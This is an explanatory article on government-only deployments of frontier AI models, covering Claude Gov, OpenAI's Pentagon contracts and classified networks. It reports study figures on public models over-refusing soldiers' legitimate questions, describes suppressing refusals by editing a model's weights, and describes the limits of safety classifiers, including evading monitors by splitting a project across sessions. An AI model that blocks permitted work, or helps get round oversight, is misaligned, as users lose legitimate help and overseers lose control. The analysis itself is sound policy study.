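# Government and National-Security-Only Deployments of Frontier AI Models

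## What are government-only AI deployments, and how did they begin?

In a government-only AI deployment, a company gives state bodies a model, a version of a model or a level of capability that the public cannot get. The best-documented cases are American. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the government now also calls the Department of War) and the intelligence agencies, and some of their models run on networks that carry secret information. Until January 2024, OpenAI's rules banned all military use of its models. By June 2025, Anthropic had a family of models that only people working in classified environments could use.

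### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then write, summarise, translate and produce computer code. GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Microsoft installed for US intelligence in 2024, was a frontier model then but is now far behind the frontier.

Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. These refusals get in the way of some government customers, because intelligence analysts routinely read about weapons, killings and covert operations, and a model tuned for the public may refuse to summarise that material. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, drew on a freedom-of-information lawsuit to show that the US military wanted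 a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

Refusals come from the model itself. The safety stack is the set of safeguards that run around the model, chiefly classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block forbidden use. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI promises to run the stack itself, from the cloud, and to keep updating the classifiers so that it can check whether the Pentagon respects its limits. It also denies supplying any "guardrails off" model. A customer could therefore have a model that refuses very little and still be blocked by the developer's classifiers. If a customer runs the model on its own machines, where the developer can't see how it is used, the model's refusals might be the only obstacle.

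A classified network is a government computer network that carries secret or top-secret information and has no connection to the public internet. US officials sort sensitive information into three main levels, which DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. The Pentagon has a separate scale for the cloud services that hold its data, set out in the Defense Information Systems Agency's (DISA) *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide*. Level 2 covers information approved for public release, levels 4 and 5 cover controlled but unclassified information, and Impact Level 6 (IL6) covers classified information up to secret. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, an IL6 provider must dedicate infrastructure to government work, house it in facilities approved for classified material, separate it physically from other customers and connect it only to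 SIPRNet, the Pentagon's secret-level network. Staff who can access the data must meet additional citizenship requirements.

Impact Level 7 (IL7) does not appear on DISA's scale. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, and the Pentagon uses it that way in its announcements.

### Four arrangements

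"Giving the government AI" can mean at least four things, and they carry different risks.

One kind of government-only deployment uses a model that a developer alters for state customers, by further training or by reducing refusals, and offers to nobody else. The clearest example is Claude Gov, which Anthropic built exclusively for US national security customers and which refuses less than the public Claude when handling classified information. A contractor can also make the alterations. Anyone may download and retrain Meta's Llama models, and Scale AI, a data and software company, offers the Pentagon a version called Defense Llama, according to Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024).

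An ordinary model can run on a classified network without being changed. *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024) described a GPT-4-based system that Microsoft had put on an isolated cloud for US intelligence agencies. Only the agencies had access to this installation, which let them use the model on top-secret files. This is a borderline case of a government-only deployment because the isolation protected government secrets without restricting public access to GPT-4.

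When a developer withholds a model from the public, only selected users have access to its capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 organisations because it judged the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. According to unnamed sources in Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign communications for the United States, was among these organisations.

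Early access for testing is also exclusive, but only until the model's public release. A government body receives the model beforehand to measure its capabilities. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes a 2024 example in which the company gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the UK's AI Safety Institute before launch, and the institute tested it and shared the results with its American counterpart. In principle, testers examine a model and do not put it to work, but the separation is not strict. Axios also reported that British counterparts of the NSA have said they have access to Mythos through the same institute, now called the AI Security Institute.

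A product can belong to more than one of these groups. Claude Gov, for example, is an altered version that runs on classified networks. The distinctions still matter for arguments about safety, because only withholding a model keeps a dangerous capability from the public. An altered version or a classified installation may change what a state can do, and how visibly it acts, while everyone else uses much the same technology.

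### From a deleted ban to Claude Gov

OpenAI's usage policies used to forbid activity with a high risk of physical harm, and they named "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. On 10 January 2024 the company published a new version that still banned using the service to harm people, and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but no longer mentioned military and warfare. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) brought the change to light.

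OpenAI first explained the deletion as a matter of readability, saying that a broad principle such as not harming others is easy to grasp and applies in many settings. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, then added that the company wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and that the new wording allowed it to discuss such work. This second explanation accounts for the deletion much better. Felix would not say whether the ban on harm covered all military use. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about the risks of military use, argued that the company had replaced a test of safety with a test of legality, which much warfare would pass. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought OpenAI had left itself room to support military operations so long as it did not directly develop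 weapons. OpenAI's later Pentagon agreement supports Khlaaf's reading, since it permits "all lawful purposes" within limits that the company says it can enforce. Reports that OpenAI was writing software for the Pentagon appeared a week after the deletion, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024).

Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and resold its tools, was already further along. Its team had begun work on an isolated system in 2022, while OpenAI's ban still stood, and the system went live in early May 2024. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge, told Manson that no major language model had operated fully apart from the internet before. He said the model was static, meaning that it could read the files users gave it but did not learn from them, so one analyst's secrets could not appear in another's answers.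 About 10,000 people could in theory use it. Nearly all of this relies on Chappell's account, since neither the CIA nor the Office of the Director of National Intelligence responded to questions, and the agencies had yet to test and accredit the system.

In June 2024, Anthropic instead kept its general usage policy and wrote exceptions into contracts with selected agencies. The exceptions allowed legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for instance to combat human trafficking, uncover covert influence campaigns or give early warning of military action. The bans on weapons design, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations remained. Anthropic limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, the second level on its scale of how dangerous a model might be. At the same time, it made two smaller models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, available through the marketplace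 that Amazon Web Services runs for the US intelligence agencies. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) keeps the Level 2 limit and adds domestic surveillance to the bans that no exception lifts.

Two announcements followed in one week of November 2024, the first from Meta. Its licence terms for Llama had ruled out military, warfare, nuclear and espionage uses, as Mobile World Live noted, and Deccan Herald's *Meta AI models to be now used for US military purposes* called the new permission an exception to that policy. US defence and security agencies and their contractors could now use the models, as could bodies in the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, named 14 companies that would help. Their work ranged from Oracle's summaries of aircraft maintenance documents to Scale AI's retraining of Llama for planning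 operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta was granting permission more than access, because any military could already have downloaded Llama and Meta had little means of stopping it from using the model.

Days later Anthropic and Palantir, the data-analysis company, announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use the Claude 3 and 3.5 models inside Palantir's software, on Amazon's cloud, at IL6. Contractors like Palantir matter because few companies are accredited to run services at the secret level. Palantir's accreditation let Anthropic offer Claude on a secret network without building one. The partners promised that Claude would process large bodies of data faster, find patterns, help review documents and support urgent decisions, while officials kept the authority to decide. The only performance figure they gave was that an American insurer had cut an underwriting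 process from two weeks to three hours, which is little evidence of how well Claude would do intelligence work.

OpenAI followed on 28 January 2025 by announcing ChatGPT Gov, a product for office work rather than intelligence work, in *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025). It gave agencies GPT-4o, the flagship model that the public also had, under OpenAI's usual policies and at security levels up to IL5, which does not cover classified data. The new feature was that agencies could host the software in their own Microsoft cloud. OpenAI's government sales lead, Felipe Millon, said this would let them authorise it faster, according to GovCIO Media's *OpenAI Eyes Fed Efficiency with ChatGPT Gov*. OpenAI also reported that more than 90,000 government users had sent over 18 million messages since the start of 2024. That is some 200 messages per user in about a year, which is fairly light use. The company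 was considering extending ChatGPT Gov to Microsoft's classified clouds.

In June 2025 Anthropic, a leading developer, announced Claude Gov, a set of models it had built only for national security customers, using their feedback. Until then, apart from contractors' adaptations such as Defense Llama, agencies had used public models under new permissions and in new places. According to Washington Technology's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, Anthropic said that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using the models, and a person familiar with the product said that it could run in top-secret environments. Larger deals soon followed. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. In May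 2026 the War Department announced eight companies for its IL6 and IL7 networks, but Anthropic was not among them. By September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

### Why the developers did it, and what is in dispute

The companies gave overlapping reasons. Meta's was the most openly geopolitical. Clegg argued that an open-source standard would come to underlie AI worldwide, that China was racing to supply it, and that democracies would be better off with an American one. When Anthropic won a Pentagon award of up to $200 million in July 2025, it wrote that democracies should keep their technological lead to guard against authoritarian misuse. A year earlier it had argued more modestly that early warning of military action leaves time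 for diplomacy. OpenAI cited government efficiency and American leadership in January 2025, and later spoke of giving the country's defenders the best tools because AI will bring new risks. The agencies wanted the technology as well. Sheetal Patel of the CIA said in 2024 that she wanted the United States to win the race to apply generative AI to intelligence data. All of these statements come from sellers or an eager buyer, and money was surely a reason too.

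These are all arguments for supplying the state. In their announcements of 2024 and early 2025, the companies did not argue that a model was too dangerous for the public and should therefore go to selected agencies. That argument became prominent with Mythos, and it supports the general claim that limiting a dangerous model to states lowers catastrophic risk, the risk of mass-casualty or society-wide harm through misuse, accident or loss of control of AI. If some capabilities would let a small group do enormous damage, every extra user adds a chance that somebody will try. States are few, have experience guarding dangerous things, and can use a head start to repair weaknesses before attackers learn to exploit them.

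Any of those steps can fail. Spies can steal a model, and a rival developer can release an equal one within months. The head start is also of little use if the agencies responsible for defence lack access to the model. In April 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American banks and power plants, had no access to Mythos while other agencies were using it, according to Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

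The opposing claim is that government-only access puts dangerous capabilities, and the power they bring, in fewer and less accountable hands. Armies and intelligence services are better equipped than almost anyone to use a model for surveillance, hacking or killing, and they may get versions that refuse fewer requests. Outsiders cannot observe classified use, so the reporters, researchers and courts that catch faults in public products have little information to examine. Anthropic accepts part of this argument. When it decides whether to relax its rules for a government body, its policy's criteria include the degree of "independent and democratic oversight" of that body and its uses of AI, though this protects people only where such oversight covers classified work.

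Confining a model to a few agencies might make a terrorist attack less likely and unlawful surveillance more likely. People who agree on both effects can still disagree about the policy because they weigh the two harms differently.

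## How does a government version differ from the public model?

A developer can make a government version by changing the model itself, the software and instructions around it, or only the rules the customer accepts. Any of these can change what an analyst gets from the product. Only a change to the weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine a model's answers, produces a different model.

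### What a developer can change

Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a finished model's weights until its answers come closer to those in a set of additional examples. Fine-tuning on intelligence reports can teach a model the abbreviations and formats that specialists leave unexplained, and text in a dialect that was rare in its original training can improve its translations. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the company's lawsuit against the Pentagon, refers to a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude" for classified networks, so Claude Gov's weights differ from those of the public model.

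Refusals also depend mostly on the model's weights. Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on examples of dangerous requests and suitable refusals. To make it refuse less often, they can leave out some of those examples or add others in which the model answers. Someone who has just the finished model can detect this only by testing it.

The Pentagon agreed to supply AI companies with material to help train their models for defence work. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the July 2025 contracts with Anthropic and three rivals, worth up to $200 million each. The companies could receive military test datasets, which show a developer where its model is weak, and briefings on missions and threats. In return they would brief the department on how their models performed and where the technology was heading. The stated purpose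 was "iterative refinement" of the models for fields such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The Intercept does not report that any company trained a model on classified documents, but the government blacked out much of the paperwork.

A system prompt is text that the developer or customer places before every conversation, for example to tell the model that its users are cleared intelligence analysts. It does not change the model's weights. It can prevent refusals caused by a lack of context, though a model trained firmly against a subject may still refuse. Connecting the model to tools, such as a search engine for an agency's files or a program that runs code, also leaves the weights unchanged, but it can change what the model is able to do far more than a prompt does. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Gov mentions neither system prompts nor tools.

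Classifiers are separate from the model, so a developer that runs its own classifiers, as OpenAI does for the Pentagon, can tighten, loosen or switch them off without retraining anything.

The usage policy is a legal document and doesn't change how the model behaves. A model could still refuse foreign intelligence analysis for an agency that has Anthropic's exception for it, or readily do something that a customer's contract forbids. Developers therefore have to make a model's refusals match the customer's contract, which is much of the reason they build government versions.

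### What Anthropic claims for Claude Gov

Anthropic listed four improvements when it announced Claude Gov in June 2025: the models refuse less when handling classified information, understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret complex cybersecurity data better for analysts. The announcement gives no scores, names no languages and does not identify the public models Anthropic built them from.

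The announcement concerned classified material, which a public model might decline simply because of its secrecy markings. In its March 2026 complaint, Anthropic went further, writing that Claude Gov is less prone to refuse requests that Anthropic would prohibit for civilians, such as those involving military operations and threat analysis. Anthropic had a reason to stress this larger concession, since it was trying to show a judge how far it had already accommodated the military.

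Anthropic also wrote that it had not trained or tested Claude, including Claude Gov, for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, and that Claude could not currently do such work responsibly. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies machine learning in war, told The Intercept that the companies had announced red lines on autonomous weapons long after signing contracts to build "autonomous systems". Her objection has some merit, but "autonomous systems" could equally include supply trucks or unarmed reconnaissance drones, and the published parts of the contracts do not define the term.

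Anthropic said that the Claude Gov models "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". Two models can get different results on the same tests, however, and a model that refuses less should score differently on a test that counts refusals. Anthropic did not say whether it judged Claude Gov by the same pass marks. Developers usually publish such results in a system card, a report that accompanies a new model, but the announcement points to none for Claude Gov, and no independent evaluation of it appears to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much less it refuses, on which subjects, or whether it declines to help with a biological weapon as firmly as the public Claude does. The system cards of public models can't answer these questions, because Claude Gov has different weights.

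Even the intended behaviour is partly undisclosed. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model, and uses it in training. Anthropic wrote it for "mainline, general-access" models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The constitution does not name them, though Claude Gov is an obvious candidate.

Competitors and commentators disagree about how many safeguards remain in government models. OpenAI claimed in February 2026 that other laboratories had "reduced or removed" their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026), by the commentator thezvi, draws partly on private sources and reports that Claude Gov kept its refusals and also had classifiers outside the model that could block a request or flag it for later review. By this account,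 it was not a "helpful-only" model, meaning one that follows instructions without any training to refuse. The word "reduced" fits Anthropic's own description of Claude Gov, but there is no public evidence for "removed", at least for Claude. OpenAI did not name the companies it meant.

### Why soldiers and analysts want fewer refusals

Biddle reports that when the consumer version of ChatGPT was asked to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, it answered that it could not provide a prioritisation scheme for strikes on specific enemy combatants. The request is alarming from a member of the public but routine for an officer planning strikes in an armed conflict, whose commanders and lawyers are responsible for the legality of the work. The public model can't tell which of them is asking. The same problem arises in less lethal work, since a soldier may need to know how a terrorist group builds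 and hides its bombs in order to find them.

Researchers at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds language models for the military, tested how often public models refuse soldiers' questions (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*). US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 realistic questions that soldiers often ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers put the questions to 31 public models and searched the replies for phrases such as "I can't". Another language model then judged whether each reply containing such a phrase was a refusal, an evasion or an admission of ignorance. The table gives some of the results as percentages of the questions.

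| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded | Blank reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7 | 25.8 | 6.2 | 1.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6 | 33.5 | 6.5 | 12.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2 | 45.1 | 12.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0 | 60.3 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | 4.2 | 95.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| EdgeRunner 20B (gpt-oss-20b after military tuning) | 3.0 | 96.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
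| EdgeRunner 20B with refusals suppressed | 69.5 | 29.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the highest refusal rate, 98.2%. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, would have given an American soldier more answers than any of the American public models would. Claude's blank replies probably came from classifiers outside the model. The researchers counted them separately because a developer can remove such safeguards much more easily than it can change the model's own behaviour.

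The veterans chose questions that were likely to provoke refusals, so a soldier who uses GPT 5.2 would not necessarily be refused nineteen times out of twenty. EdgeRunner also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells a remedy for refusals. The method seems to count any reply without a typical refusal phrase as an answer, even if it is wrong. Developers have released newer models since. Still, every model received the same questions, so the choice of questions cannot explain such large differences between models.

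### What weaker refusals cost

A model can gain military knowledge without becoming more willing to answer. When EdgeRunner tuned gpt-oss-20b, a freely downloadable OpenAI model, for military use, its refusal rate barely changed, from 97.0% to 96.7%. Other research that FitzGerald and colleagues cite has found that further training can overwrite a model's safety behaviour, so the effect presumably depends on what the training examples contain. If Claude Gov refuses noticeably less than the public Claude, Anthropic probably trained it to do so, rather than this being a side effect of teaching it about intelligence reports.

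The researchers then altered the tuned model's weights to suppress refusals. The share of questions it answered rose from 3.0% to 69.5%, and its scores on other military tests fell by only 2% on average. A version that answered about 93% of the questions scored about 14% lower on the military tests and 5.6% lower on general ones, because its reasoning was wrong more often. A model that never refuses may therefore give worse advice, and a fluent wrong answer is arguably more dangerous to a soldier than a refusal.

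Refusals on non-military subjects weakened at the same time. The researchers measured how often each version declined a general set of harmful requests. A barely altered version declined 95% of them. The version that answered 69.5% of the soldiers' questions declined 57%, and the one that answered 93% declined only 10%. This was a blunt method, and a company that controls all of a model's training can be more selective. FitzGerald and colleagues recommend that developers remove only the refusals that obstruct a mission and keep others, such as refusals to help with harassment and unlawful impersonation. Still, given these figures, it isn't safe to assume that a developer can reduce refusals on one subject and leave the rest intact, and outsiders cannot check whether the other refusals are intact in Claude Gov or OpenAI's military models.

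A refusal applies to anyone who makes the request. Users of a classified network have clearance, which is a good reason to trust them with questions about explosives, but clearance doesn't show what a person intends with a particular request. An analyst who wants to monitor a former partner has the same credentials as one who is tracking a spy. Refusals also remain in a stolen copy of the model, so a stolen government version would comply with more requests than a stolen public one.

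However, refusals were never a good test of legality. ChatGPT declined the drone request without establishing whether the strikes would be lawful, and a public model that refuses nearly every military question protects nobody in particular while driving its users to other software. The narrower protections worth keeping are firm refusals of requests that no government customer should make, such as help with a biological weapon, and some resistance to plainly unlawful orders. How much of either survives in a government version depends on training choices that the developers have not published.

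### The "minimal refusal rates" documents

Anthropic acknowledges that it reduced refusals. The evidence for OpenAI is a set of contract files, and the two parties to the contract disagree about what the files are.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to extend its prototype contracts to classified networks. One of the files the government released to The Intercept was an expanded contract with OpenAI, numbered P00003. According to Biddle, it required OpenAI to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". The contract did not quantify "minimal" or describe the requests that the models should stop refusing. OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 in a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February.

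OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the company had never agreed to such language. He said the file was an earlier draft from the department, and that the department agreed to remove the wording after OpenAI rejected it.

The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for only final, signed documents and no drafts, and none of the released files was marked as a draft. When it asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the file was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, then suggested that the file might be a draft, though he was unsure what it was or why the department had released it. He promised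 a full explanation and stopped replying. Days later, the lawyer said that the file was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date. Jacob Bliss, a Pentagon spokesperson, said the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI.

The Pentagon certainly asked for the clause, since OpenAI's denial depends on having turned it down. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted it. The signed document of 6 February is the best evidence that it did, but a draft and a final text could have the same number. If an earlier, superseded contract contained the phrase, Bliss's statement would still be true but Evans's would be false. Either party could settle this by publishing the signed P00003. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its framing with some care, although the files came from the government.

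Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who had criticised OpenAI's deletion of its military ban, read "minimal refusal" as probably meaning little or no safeguards on the model. Her reading goes beyond the wording, which covers the model but not the classifiers around it. OpenAI has said that it will not supply "non-safety trained models" or remove "key technical safeguards", and Evans said that its tools refuse uses that cross its published red lines. A model that answered almost every ordinary military question and refused only at those red lines would satisfy these assurances. The Pentagon seems unlikely to want a model that refuses as often as GPT 5.2 did in EdgeRunner's test, so OpenAI has probably lowered refusals to some degree, whatever the contract calls it. The agreement that it signed on 27 February keeps the heading about refining "OpenAI Mission Models", but the government has blacked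 out everything beneath it.

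## How does a model run on a classified network, and what can its developer still see?

Classified networks are isolated to protect secrets, but this also cuts the connection that developers use to supervise their public models. Requests to a public model go to the developer's servers, where its classifiers check them and its staff can investigate anything suspicious. On a classified network, the developer can do this only if the government allows its software and employees onto the network.

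### From the question to the answer

*These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) explains the usual design through an imaginary intelligence analyst who wants the latest count of American warships in the Persian Gulf. When she types her question into a chat window, the software first searches a library of documents that she has clearance to read. The library is a vector database, which represents the meaning of each passage as a list of numbers, so a search for warships can also find a report that mentions only destroyers. The software then sends her question and the passages it found to a language model on a secure server, which uses the passages to write an answer. Engineers call this process retrieval-augmented generation.

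The library is separate from the model for security reasons. If an agency trained a model on all its files, a user with the right prompt might extract any of them. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst whose company Unstructured prepares documents for these systems, pointed out that an Iraq analyst could then ask for the real names of agents in Asia. With separate libraries she can't learn the names, because they are in neither her library nor the model's training data. However, the assistant also has less information to draw on. Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst, calls this a catch-22, because a model given too little information can't do its job.

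The model's weights also have to be on the network. Claude's were in Amazon's cloud, with Palantir's software running on top. Other companies run similar data centres. Edwards (2026) reported in *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* that Oracle has ten cloud regions for the US government and its customers. These regions handle everything from public information to top-secret material and special access programmes, which further restrict who may know a secret.

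A classifier can act on the text going into the model and on the answer before the analyst sees it. The public Claude has classifiers that sometimes intervene during a conversation. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The commentator thezvi had reported that Claude Gov's classifiers could block requests, but the ruling is better evidence because neither side disputed its account of the monitor.

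A log that quotes a secret document is itself secret, so only people with the right clearance and a need to know its contents may read it. Anthropic has employees with top-secret clearances, but a clearance alone doesn't entitle them to read any particular log. It isn't publicly clear who reviews Claude Gov's risk scores, or whether anyone does. German adds that operators often set secure systems to delete questions and answers when a session ends. This keeps secrets from accumulating, but it also destroys evidence an inspector might need to show that somebody misused the model.

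Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American for *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that, as of March 2026, the department was using Claude more like a chatbot than an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. Claude was not connected to anything that could issue a weapon command. A log of its classified work would have been fairly easy to follow, but agents would be harder to supervise because their actions would leave traces across several systems.

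### Permission to operate

Before anyone may use a new system on a government network, a senior official must sign an authorisation to operate, formally accepting the risk of running it. The company, the cloud and the model each need some form of approval first. Anthropic could rely on its partners' accreditation for the cloud, but its own clearance to work on top-secret projects took 18 months of vetting.

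Amazon and the Pentagon also test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations. The evaluators give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with established baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests and only responds to feedback. The model doesn't change after approval. Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software and has to train a replacement, which goes through the tests again. The government therefore gets a model that won't change during an operation, but any flaw also lasts longer. If someone discovered a phrase that got past Claude's refusals, Anthropic could quickly adjust the public version's classifiers, while the classified copy would remain vulnerable until officials approved a new one.

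Approval to run on secret and top-secret networks now seems to take less than three months, down from 18 months or longer, according to Reuters' *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic* (2026). The military sped up the process after its dispute with Anthropic. Reuters attributed the report of faster approvals to newer AI companies, which know how long their own applications took but may not know which checks the Pentagon shortened, skipped or ran at the same time. A company that puts its model on an already accredited cloud could reasonably get through faster. It would be more worrying if the Pentagon saved time by testing the models less.

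An approved model may not be in use yet. Breaking Defense reported that when the Pentagon announced its eight companies in May 2026, some were still finalising their contracts, and the Pentagon gave no date for their models' arrival. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another is simple, but Kahn said that software changes at the Pentagon can be "excruciating" and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Both are probably right. Replacing the model is quick, but reviewing the new one and reconnecting the tools that people built around the old one is slow.

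### What the developer keeps in three set-ups

Besides using OpenAI's cloud deployment or Claude on Palantir's platform, the government can download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and run it on its own or rented servers. The eight companies included Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron family of open-weight models, and Reflection AI, an Nvidia-backed start-up that aims to build open models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called open-source models a new effort for the department. Few details of the installations are public, so the last column of the table shows what publishing the weights implies for any model.

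| | OpenAI's cloud deployment | Claude on Palantir's platform | Open-weight model the government runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the developer monitor use? | Yes, by its own account, through classifiers and cleared staff | No, it sees neither prompts nor risk scores | No |
| Can it update the safeguards? | Yes, by its own account | Only with the approval of the government and the cloud provider | No, though it can publish a new version that the government may ignore |
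| Can it withdraw the model? | It can end the contract if the government breaks the terms | It has no technical means and can only stop supplying new models | No |
| Would it learn of an incident? | Probably, if a classifier flags it or cleared staff notice it | Only if the government or a contractor tells it | Only if the government tells it |

The evidence is strongest for Claude. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it can influence how Claude works for the Pentagon only before deployment. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, denied that it has any back door or remote "kill switch", according to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in making these statements, because the Pentagon had accused it of being able to disrupt military operations, but the government did not rebut them and the district court accepted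 them. Anthropic therefore relied on the Pentagon's promise to follow its usage policy and had no way to check whether it did.

In practice, Anthropic learns about problems when customers complain. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and once Anthropic found out, it worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Agencies have much more reason to report refusals that obstruct their work than answers the model should have refused to give, so a developer that depends on complaints will mostly hear arguments for loosening its model.

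A developer can face consequences for asking how its model is used. An Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. The Pentagon later listed this among its reasons for treating the company as a security risk, although Anthropic had confirmed that it did not object to the use.

The developer of an open-weight model gives up control when it publishes the weights. The government can then retrain the model as it likes, much as EdgeRunner retrained OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b to suppress its refusals, and no company can cut off access. Michael argued that relying on any one partner is irresponsible, and open weights are the surest way to avoid doing so. They also let outside researchers examine the original model, but not the government's modified version.

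The customer can't see everything either. In Anthropic's appeal, the government argued that the company's software could contain red-line restrictions the government did not know about, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The worry has some basis, because tests only sample a model's behaviour and can miss how it responds to an unusual prompt. But it applies to every developer's models, including those whose weights the government holds.

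### Can OpenAI check its own red lines?

OpenAI claims that its architecture will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, which concern mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. That requires its classifiers to have access to the relevant use and detect violations, and its staff to be able to act on what they find.

Running the models only in the cloud helps OpenAI see how they are used, because requests have to pass through servers where its classifiers can operate. A copy on an edge device, a computer in the field such as a laptop or the one inside a drone, could run without those classifiers. But the new architecture doesn't cover other routes by which OpenAI's models have reached the government, including the GPT-4 system that Microsoft isolated for intelligence agencies and the copies of ChatGPT Gov that agencies can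 host themselves. Classifiers also can't track an answer after someone copies it into another program.

OpenAI also argues, too strongly, that its models can't power fully autonomous weapons from the cloud because such weapons would need a model on the device. A drone that has to keep working while the enemy jams its radio does need its software on board. However, military pilots already fly drones over satellite links, and a program in a data centre could send commands over the same links. A cloud model could also choose targets for a weapon that runs much simpler software. Cloud hosting is no obstacle to mass surveillance, since an agency would sift large amounts of personal data in a data centre anyway.

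The word "independently" also needs qualification, because at best OpenAI's own people would do the checking, under conditions that the government controls. OpenAI says that cleared engineers will help the government on site and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop", without explaining what they will review. The government grants those clearances and can revoke them. An employee who found a violation on a secret network could not lawfully describe it to uncleared colleagues or to a journalist. OpenAI could terminate the contract, but its managers might have to decide without knowing exactly what had happened.

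It is also uncertain whether OpenAI can block a request against the government's wishes. The Jerusalem Post, citing Reuters, reported that the Pentagon was pressing developers to offer models on classified networks without many of their standard restrictions. The Pentagon also accused Anthropic of seeking an "operational veto" through a usage policy that Anthropic could not enforce. A classifier that stops a request in the middle of an operation is much closer to a veto than that policy was. Either the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI something it had condemned in Anthropic, or OpenAI's power is narrower than its announcement implies. OpenAI's published contract clauses limit how the Pentagon may use the models but don't mention the safety stack. The classifiers may well run as OpenAI describes, but the only public evidence that the contract protects them is OpenAI's own statement.

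### What a classifier can know about purpose

If the classifiers do run as described, they can process the analyst's question, the attached documents and the model's answer, but whether a use crosses a red line often depends on facts that appear in none of these. An analyst might upload a list of phone numbers with their locations and ask which of the owners had met. The request would look the same whether the phones belonged to a terrorist cell abroad or to the organisers of a protest in Ohio. It would not show whether a court had approved the collection of the data or what the analyst would do with the result. OpenAI's ban on domestic surveillance also applies to intentional use, and the user's intent is seldom clear from a prompt.

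Someone who wanted to avoid detection could divide a forbidden project into ordinary tasks, such as translating messages and matching names, and spread them over many sessions. To notice the pattern, a monitor would need records that connect the sessions, and systems that delete their history don't keep those records.

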